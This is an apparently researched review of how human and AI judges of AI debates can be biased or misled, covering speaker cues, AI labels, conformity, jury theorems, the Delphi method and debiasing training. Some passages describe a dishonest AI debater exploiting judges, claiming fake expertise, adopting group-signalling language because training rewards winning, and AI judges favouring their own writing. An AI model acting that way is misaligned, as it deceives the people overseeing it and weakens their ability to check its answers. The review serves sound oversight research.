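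Jury instructions are meant to improve verdicts without changing jurors' attitudes. Mitchell and colleagues found less racial bias in experiments that gave mock jurors legal instructions. In one such experiment, by Pfeifer and Ogloff (1991), white students rated a Black defendant as guiltier than a white one, but the difference disappeared when the students were told what the prosecution had to prove.

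Instructions about bias itself have less support. Elek and Hannaford-Agor tested one that warned mock jurors about implicit bias and found no significant effect on judgements of guilt. But their jurors showed none of the usual racial bias even without the warning, so there was little bias for it to reduce.

A specific standard may help for the same reason that considering the opposite does. The legal scholar Cynthia Lee has proposed a version of considering the opposite for jurors, who would imagine the same events with the races of the people involved reversed. Judges of a debate could ask themselves whether they would accept an argument if the other speaker had made it.

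### Speaker cues in AI debates

If two copies of the same model debate each other, neither has an accent or group membership that the other lacks, so developers get some protection from prejudice without doing anything. But what a debater writes can still make it seem to belong to a group, and training will encourage such writing if it wins debates.

Dialect is the clearest example of prejudice against the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models, including GPT-4, statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them of crimes. These models are old, but a debate that uses an AI judge needs a similar test. Research on accents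 suggests that human judges may have the same prejudice.

A debater can also use words or examples that suggest a political allegiance. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen found that students' support for a welfare policy depended mostly on which party they thought supported it, even when the policy was much more or less generous than their own side would normally favour. However, in a larger experiment on many issues, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that arguments persuaded partisans about as much when their party's leader took the opposite position as when the experimenters didn't mention the leader's position, although that position also affected people's opinions.

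A debater can also claim expertise in a few words. A human expert's credentials are evidence because most people can't get them without knowing the subject. But a model can easily write "as a cardiologist" in support of either answer, so the judge should ignore the claim. A debater can adopt a confident tone just as easily. In the experiments on source credibility, the sources had reputations outside the text, whereas a debater's claim about itself gives the judge no evidence unless the judge can check it.

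In debates between different models, AI judges may have a form of group identity. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to rate their own writing above that of other models or people, even when human raters considered the texts equally good. A model that judges a debate between itself and another model may therefore favour its own side, even if it isn't told which side that is.

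As a safeguard, a separate model could rewrite both debaters' arguments in the same neutral style, removing dialect, political language and unsupported claims of expertise. The model would have to leave quotations unchanged, and researchers would need to check that the rewriting didn't weaken one side's reasoning. A rule against claiming credentials is simpler and less risky.

### Telling people that AI wrote the argument

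Judges of AI debates normally know that a machine wrote the arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing this changes how persuasive a message is. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Most people believed the label they saw, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

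This agrees with the finding that an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by a similar amount when people thought it was a human expert. The result may not apply to every kind of message or last indefinitely. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* notes that the data are from 2024 and that the messages were deliberately factual and logical, which may have reduced the suspicion people often have of AI. Calling the model an expert may also have offset some distrust.

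Labels do seem to matter for bare claims. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people thought headlines less accurate when they were labelled as written by AI, whether or not the headlines were true and whether or not AI had really written them. Theories of persuasion would predict a stronger effect for headlines than for reasoned messages, because a headline gives readers little to assess besides its source. This suggests that labels should matter less in a full debate than on social media.

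The Debrief, a science news site, reported a more troubling result from an experiment on AI-written information. Telling people that AI was involved made them less likely to believe correct information and more likely to believe misinformation. The label therefore made people worse at telling true claims from false ones, whereas the headline labels made participants more sceptical of both.

The distinction matters because both sides of a debate between two AI systems would carry the same label. Suppose the honest debater's arguments multiply the odds of the right answer by 9, and the dishonest debater's divide them by 4. An undecided judge would end at odds of 2.25, a probability of 0.69. If the label weakened both effects, to 3 and 2, the judge would still choose the right answer, but with a probability of 0.60. If it weakened the honest side's effect to 3 and strengthened the dishonest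 side's to 5, the probability would fall to about 0.38 and the judge would choose the wrong answer. The experiment tested isolated pieces of information, with no opponent to point out what was false, so researchers would have to run the same debates with and without labels to see whether the label has this effect.

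## Conformity, discussion and voting among judges

A panel of judges should do better than one judge, because the other members can outvote one who makes a mistake. But judges who hear each other may copy each other's mistakes. How much a panel gains depends on how its members influence each other and how often they are wrong about the same things.

### Why judges follow each other

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence, which can be good Bayesian reasoning because the others may know better. Under normative influence, people want to fit in and may say things they don't believe, which only hides a judge's real view from the panel.

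In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested conformity with an easy task. Each participant sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The others were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) report an error rate of 36.8% for Asch's 123 participants when the group was wrong, and an average of 25% across 44 close replications.

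Franzen and Mader ran the experiment again with students in Bern, each facing five confederates. Students who received only a flat fee were wrong on 33% of the trials in which the group was wrong. Those who also earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer were wrong on 25%. The students then answered five political questions in the same way. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% said yes if the confederates had said yes, and 29% said yes if the confederates had said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The students answered aloud, so some may have hidden their opinions rather than changed them.

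Payment does not always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996) in which participants had to identify men they had seen in pictures. A prize for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if both kinds of influence are at work. The prize gives people a reason to ignore the group when they can see the answer, and to consider what others think when they can't. Judges of AI debates will often be unable to see the answer themselves.

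Anonymity reduces normative influence. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that Deutsch and Gerard found less conformity when people answered anonymously than when they could see each other, though some remained. Having a single ally also reduces conformity. When Asch had one confederate give the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors.

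### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out what a panel gains from majority voting if its members don't influence each other. Suppose each judge chooses between two answers and is right with the same probability, above 0.5, and the judges' errors are independent. The majority on a panel of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is then more likely to be right than any one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

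If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With five such judges the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

The judges don't have to be equally good. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites proofs that, under mild conditions, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as judges are added if their average accuracy stays above 50%. Below 50%, voting reduces accuracy. For example, if three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further.

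Independence is the harder condition to meet. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors are not independent in Condorcet's sense, because they all see the same evidence. If a forged document fools one careful juror, it will probably fool the others. Even a huge jury of careful people will therefore be right only about as often as the evidence points to the correct verdict. The same applies to judges who all read the same debate transcript.

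### When judges share a bias

Judges can also share a weakness. Suppose 30% of questions trigger a bias that affects every judge, and each judge is right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest. A single judge is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 65% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 21.6% of the questions that trigger the bias and 89.6% of the others, or about 69% overall.

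The table compares this panel with one whose members are just as biased, but on different questions. In the last column, each judge still has a 30% chance of being biased on any question, independently of the others.

| Number of judges | Majority right, same questions trigger the bias (%) | Majority right, different questions trigger it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 71.8 |
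| 5 | 70.8 | 76.5 |
| 9 | 71.6 | 82.8 |
| 101 | 70.0 | 99.9 |

With a shared bias, accuracy peaks at nine judges and then falls slightly. A small panel sometimes gets a question right despite the bias because a few members happen to resist it, but in a large panel the biased majority almost always wins. Accuracy therefore settles at 70%, the share of questions that don't trigger the bias. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances have pushed its members' chance of being right below 50%.

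The same paper has a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth, in the sense of how much the split of its votes varies:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *γ* is the correlation between any two judges' correctness. In the example, *γ* is about 0.23, so even a very large panel is equivalent to only about four independent judges (1/0.23).

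Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence, and the example has the same problem. The judges are independent within each kind of question, but they are incompetent on 30% of questions. Over all the questions together, they are competent on average but no longer independent.

A partial remedy may not make a large panel any more accurate. Raising each judge's accuracy on the troublesome questions from 30% to 45% leaves the panel's limit at 70%, because the majority will still be wrong on them. Raising it to 55% removes the limit. Adding judges who don't share the bias can also work. If slightly more than 40% of the panel were immune to the bias and right 80% of the time on every question, average accuracy on the troublesome questions would pass 50%, and a large enough panel would get most of them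 right.

### How copying wastes information

Even judges who reason perfectly and share no bias can lose their independence by listening to each other. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this happens in a 1992 paper on information cascades.

Suppose judges who are each right 60% of the time announce their verdicts in turn, and the first two both choose answer A. Their verdicts multiply the odds on A by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the third judge's own impression favours B, that divides the odds by only 1.5, so the third judge should still say A. Every later judge should also say A, whatever their own impressions, so their verdicts add no information.

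If the first two judges disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first. So if judges who find the odds even go by their own impression, the panel's answer is whatever the first pair to agree chose. That pair, and therefore the panel, is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, whether the panel has twenty members or a thousand. If 101 of these judges had voted in private, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

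### Influence and the wisdom of crowds

A panel that reports probabilities or quantities can average them instead of voting. Galton (1907) looked at 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair and found that the middle guess was within 1% of the truth. This became known as the wisdom of crowds. It depends on errors in opposite directions, as an identity shows:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

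Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 130 and 140. Their average is 110, so its squared error is 100. The average squared error of the individuals is 750 and the variance is 650. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise them to 100, 105, 115 and 120. The average squared error falls to 162.5 and the variance to 62.5. Each person is now more accurate, but the group's average is still 110, so its squared error is still 100. The closer agreement is also misleading, because the true answer is now at the edge of their range of guesses.

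Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found much the same in an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between estimates, some saw the answers of the other eleven people in their session, some saw only the average, and some saw neither. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accuracy, so they had little reason to conform except to get better answers.

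Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the spread of students' answers without significantly reducing the group's error. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and these students became more confident than those who saw no one else's estimates. An editor or a court that consulted such a group would get a confident consensus and might not realise that it was little evidence that the group was right.

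Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied in 2017 that the effect depends on who influences whom. In their experiment (also reported in Becker's dissertation), 1,360 people estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some were in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average answer. In other networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else.

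In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, roughly as expected from the earlier experiment. But individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's improved by only 3%, and their group average did not improve. Becker argues that the earlier experiment was too small to detect the gain.

The gain seems to come from who changes their mind. The model behind the experiment is

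new estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × average of neighbours' estimates

where *w* is how much weight people give their own estimate. People who started closer to the truth tended to revise less, as if they had a higher *w*. Suppose the truth is 100, one person guesses 100 with a *w* of 0.8, and another guesses 140 with a *w* of 0.4. They move to 108 and 116, and their average improves from 120 to 112.

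In the unequal networks, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. A dominant member can likewise make a panel's judgement more or less accurate.

Equal influence isn't always best, though. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and Becker. When a few first guesses were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a plain average gives those guesses full weight. When the first guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence did better. Outliers should be less of a problem on a panel of judges that reports probabilities, because a probability can't go above 1. That is some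 reason to prefer equal influence there.

### Discussion

In most of these experiments, people saw each other's numbers but not the reasons behind them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could talk. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Then, in groups of five, they had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions.

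The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. People's later answers to questions they hadn't discussed improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so a second try alone does not explain the difference. Navajas and colleagues also tested seven simple rules that groups might have followed, such as taking the middle guess or trusting the most confident member, and the groups did better than any of these rules would have. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

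Discussion made people within a group more alike, but it made the groups differ more from each other. Combining several groups that hadn't spoken to each other helped for this reason. A single discussion among everyone would have lost this benefit.

*Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes a theory of why discussion works, in which reasoning evolved for persuading others and for assessing their attempts to persuade. On this view, people are biased and lazy when they look for reasons for their own opinions, but much more demanding when they assess other people's. Confirmation bias then does less harm in a group whose members disagree, because each person builds a case for one side and the others check it.

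Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether good arguments persuade people or whether groups just follow their most confident member. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though many people say there isn't enough information. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

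When participants read an argument against their answer, many switched to the right answer and hardly any switched to a wrong one. People who were very confident in a wrong answer were as likely to switch as those who were unsure. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those convinced could then solve new problems of the same kind alone, so they had understood the argument.

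Anyone can verify the answers to these problems once they see the explanation. Some debates can be settled this way, for example by a quotation, but many cannot. Judges of an AI debate also see opposing arguments before they talk to each other, so their own discussion may add less. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that discussion after a debate did not make human judges more accurate.

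### When discussion makes a bias worse

If most members of a group already lean the same way, discussion tends to move them further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarisation. One explanation is informational influence, since the group produces more arguments for the side it already favours. Another is normative influence, since members want to hold the favoured view at least as strongly as the others do.

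Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied about 500 mock juries that awarded punitive damages. Juries usually awarded more than their median member had favoured before the discussion. In about a quarter of cases, they awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

Judges are sometimes right to become more extreme after discussion. Suppose three judges have each seen different, independent evidence, and each has moved from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6. If they pool what they know, the odds should be 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. But if all three are at 0.6 because they read the same argument, pooling should leave them at 0.6. Judges of the same debate are close to the second case, so they should be suspicious if talking to people who already agree with them makes them much surer.

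Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) asked in *Bias in Judgment* whether groups are more or less biased than individuals. They concluded that the answer depends on how strong the bias is, how the group reaches its decision and what its members would have decided alone.

When a group goes with the majority, it can increase or reduce its members' bias, depending on how close the case is. Suppose that in a close case, an irrelevant fact about a defendant raises each juror's chance of voting guilty from 50% to 60%. For a jury of three, the chance of a guilty verdict rises from 50% to 64.8%, so a bias of 10 points becomes one of almost 15. If the same fact raises each juror's chance from 85% to 95% in a one-sided case, the jury's chance rises only from 93.9% to 99.3%, and the bias shrinks to about 5 points. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999) found this pattern in mock trials where some jurors had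 read prejudicial news stories, with deliberation increasing the stories' effect when the evidence was ambiguous and reducing it when the evidence was clear.

One member who sees the right answer can also convince the rest of the group, as Trouche and colleagues observed. If each of three members independently has a 40% chance of seeing it, the group is right unless all three miss it, which gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. A majority vote would be right 35.2% of the time. Discussion is therefore most useful when somebody can demonstrate the answer and most dangerous in close cases where nobody can.

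### Private verdicts and diverse panels

An easy precaution is to have judges record a verdict privately before they hear from each other. This prevents cascades and preserves independent votes. It also makes people harder to sway. Deutsch and Gerard found much less conformity among participants who had written down their own judgement first.

Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018) tested how discussion affects accuracy when pairs of people estimate quantities. Pairs who discussed a question without first making private estimates did much worse than pairs who made them, apparently because they considered a narrower range of answers. After private estimates, discussion helped on questions where wild errors were possible, but on questions with a limited range of answers it did about as well as averaging the two estimates. Since probabilities have a limited range, a panel that reports them may gain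 little from discussion.

A panel needs members who make different mistakes to counter a bias that its judges would otherwise share, because private voting does not reduce a shared bias. Sommers (2006) compared all-white mock juries with juries of four white and two Black members in a case with a Black defendant. The mixed juries talked longer and covered more of the facts. White jurors also made fewer factual mistakes on mixed juries, so the improvement did not come only from what the Black jurors said.

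Choosing judges from different backgrounds is only an indirect way to get judges who make different errors. People who differ in age, race and politics may still all prefer longer arguments or trust technical language. Organisers could instead give candidate judges questions with known answers and choose people who tend to get different ones wrong. This matters more if the debaters have trained against the panel, because they gain by finding arguments that fool most of its members at once.

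### Weighting judges by confidence

A majority vote treats a judge who is certain the same as one who is guessing. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. If they err independently, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than asking the best judge alone. The best weight for an independent judge with accuracy *p* is

weight = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This gives the best judge a weight of about 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each, so the best judge's vote should decide the outcome even when both of the others disagree with it.

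A panel rarely knows its members' accuracy, but they may be able to tell each other how sure they are. Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, had pairs of people say which of two brief displays contained a slightly brighter pattern. Each person answered privately, and if they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. The results fitted a model in which partners share their confidence on each trial:

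sensitivity of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each person can detect the difference. Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.41 together. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, so the first person would do better alone. The pair outperforms its stronger member only when the weaker one is more than about 41% as sensitive. Below that, the weaker partner's confidence misleads the pair, because it is based on a much poorer view of the pattern.

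Confidence may not indicate who is right on questions that trigger a shared bias. Koriat (2012) paired the answers of people who had not talked to each other and always took the more confident person's answer. This method was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong, because people were more confident in the popular answer whether or not it was correct.

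Evidence from AI debates is also mixed. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, almost the same gain. UK AISI lists the use of confidence weighting in AI training as an open problem. For now, weighting judges by their record on questions with known answers would be safer than weighting them by their stated confidence.

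Another option is to rely on the people who change their answers least after seeing other people's. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) improved groups' estimates this way in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. Their result fits Becker's finding that more accurate people revise less. But a judge who firmly holds a mistaken belief would also revise little, so the method seems risky on politically divisive questions.

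### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to let people learn from each other without the social pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts. It usually has four steps:

1. Each expert answers privately.
2. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons for them.
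3. The experts revise their answers, again privately, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle.
4. The coordinator combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the accuracy of the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of independent first answers in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is a good record, although many of the experiments used students and general knowledge questions instead of experts and forecasts.

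Anonymity does not protect a Delphi panel from errors that most of its members make. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions and saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They still influenced each other substantially, even on questions of pure logic. A group's final performance depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly.

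A judge in the minority who sees only a numerical summary learns that most of the panel disagrees, but not whether they have a good reason. On questions with a demonstrable answer, the experiments by Trouche and colleagues suggest that a single good argument could persuade the whole panel, if the coordinator passes it on. A Delphi panel judging debates should therefore circulate anonymous reasons along with the votes, and the organisers should keep the first private votes to check whether later rounds improved on them.

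## Training, warning, selecting and rewarding judges

Combining verdicts does little to correct a mistake that most of the panel makes, so the judges may need to improve. Organisers could warn them about manipulation, train them, give them a procedure to follow, pay them for correct verdicts or look for people who already judge well. Any of these can seem to work when it doesn't, because judges who become more suspicious will reject more false claims even if they are no better at telling them from true ones.

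### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After a lesson on misinformation, the judge accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If half of the claims are true, the judge is right 70% of the time both before and after the lesson, even though the drop in accepted false claims looks like a success by itself.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates ability from caution. It assumes that each claim seems true to some degree, that true claims seem truer on average, and that the judge accepts every claim above some cut-off, known as the response criterion. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the usual measures:

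*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims the judge accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between a typical true claim and a typical false one. The criterion, *c*, is higher for a more cautious judge.

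| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| After the lesson | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.29 |

The lesson changed only the judge's caution. Subtracting the acceptance rate for false claims from the rate for true ones would have given the right answer here, since the gap is 40 points both times, but this method can mislead. A very strict judge who accepts 30% of true claims and 5% of false ones also has a *d′* of about 1.1, but a gap of only 25 points.

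Whether extra caution does harm depends on how many claims are false. The lesson lowers the judge's accuracy from 78% to 62% if 90% of the claims are true, and raises it from 62% to 78% if 90% are false. With news, people already tend to be too cautious. Pfänder and Altay collected 303 results from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of those results, but made more mistakes about true news than about false news in 203.

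In a debate between two answers, being equally suspicious of both sides doesn't change which answer the judge picks. A judge who compares one true claim with one false claim, and picks whichever seems truer, is right with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The judge above has a 78% chance of being right both before and after the lesson. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, suspicion does affect the verdict.

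*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists three reasons why people accept false claims: difficulty telling true claims from false ones, a low threshold for accepting any claim, and myside bias, which here means a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own side. A warning could make myside bias worse if judges apply it only to the debater they already disagree with.

### Warnings and inoculation

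General warnings are easy to give, but they seem to make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true and false headlines alike.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the two parts of inoculation as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to a virus and suggested that a weak dose could build resistance. He tested this with beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing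 one's teeth. People who first read a few arguments against such a belief, along with replies to them, resisted a later attack better than people who had read only arguments in its favour.

McGuire's method protects a belief whether or not it is true. A debater who speaks first can tell the judge what the opponent will say and why it is wrong, and might do this just as well when defending the wrong answer. Newer versions of the method therefore teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of defending a particular belief.

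For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos of this kind, each about one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating or personal attacks. In the first five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one and then rated invented social media posts. The videos made people better at recognising the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They also made people better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, but by less, 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations.

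They also showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and later asked some viewers which technique a headline used. Viewers did slightly better than people who had not seen the advertisements, by about as much as a rise from 50% to 54.5% correct. This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest.

These tests measure whether people notice a technique, and the posts that used one were not always false. In a debate, the honest side might use emotional language while the dishonest side stays calm. A judge who has learned to distrust emotional language would then be more likely to choose the wrong answer.

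### The dispute over discrimination

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of two inoculation games, Bad News and Go Viral!. In Bad News, players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six common techniques for doing so. The earlier studies had compared average ratings of headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham instead calculated the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each point of the rating scale, which measures how well players discriminate between true and false headlines regardless of how cautious they are. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination, and players rated more headlines of both kinds as false.

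One of the exceptions was an experiment with 1,002 people in India, where discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations after they played Bad News. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the two sets in reverse order. They found no significant change in discrimination. Their experiment was too small to detect a very small benefit, and some of the other tests they list showed one, though never above 0.2 standard deviations.

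Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, came closer to the supporters' view after reading this, but pointed out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't help. Evidence from elsewhere is less favourable. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy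 training made people more inclined to judge information false, but no better at telling true from false. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that these reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical.

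People may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody prompts them. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025), Wang, Phillips and colleagues showed the video about emotional language to people scrolling through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of posts invented to test that technique. The effect disappeared with real posts, or with posts that used other techniques as well. Unlike people scrolling through a feed, judges are at least trying to assess what they read, but the arguments in a debate will also mix several techniques.

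The benefits also fade. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, cite evidence that the effect of the emotional-language video wears off within 48 hours. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of an inoculation game had gone after two months, but lasted three if people took repeated tests in between. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* attributes much of this decline to forgetting. Organisers who try inoculation should therefore do it shortly before the debate, and check how it affects judges' acceptance of true claims as well as false ones.

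### Debiasing training

Training takes longer than a warning and gives people practice. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a 30-minute video and a 60-minute computer game in two experiments. Together, the experiments covered six biases, including confirmation bias and anchoring. The game put players in situations that tend to produce these biases. After each level, it explained the biases, showed players how biased their choices had been and gave them practice problems. It taught strategies such as looking for alternative explanations and for evidence against one's hypothesis.

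The training games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or three months later. The training videos reduced it by at least about 19% at both times. People improved both on the kinds of problem the training had covered and on kinds it had not. However, they knew that researchers were testing them, a reminder that a judge with a real case does not have.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed the reminder by having business students in Paris play one of the games and solve a case in an ordinary class, with nothing to connect the two. In the case, which is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, a racing team had to decide whether to compete despite possible engine failure. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed looked inconclusive. Only students who compared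 it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that engines nearly always failed in the cold.

Of the 108 students who did the case before any training, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played the training game. That is a relative reduction of 19%, although the paper's abstract gives 29%. Students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had trained within the past 11 days.

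This is encouraging, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the students' choice of training session determined their group, and the trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this, and the effect remained when they compared only students who had trained within a few days of the case. Second, withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one, so training that merely made students more cautious would have produced the same result. Signal detection theory was meant to solve this problem. The trained students' written reasons suggest that they looked harder for contrary evidence, but a second case in which racing was correct would be a better test.

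Effects across the field are smaller. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants, and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) also describes the gains in earlier studies as fairly modest in size and duration.

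There is much less evidence on whether training lasts or carries over to other tasks. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, and only one of these tested a different task or context. In the more recent *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, high school students learned to avoid seeing causes where there were none. Six months later they still did better than untrained students on a task with a different setting and content. Longer education can also help. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study in which social science students' statistical reasoning improved more during their degrees than that of humanities or natural science students.

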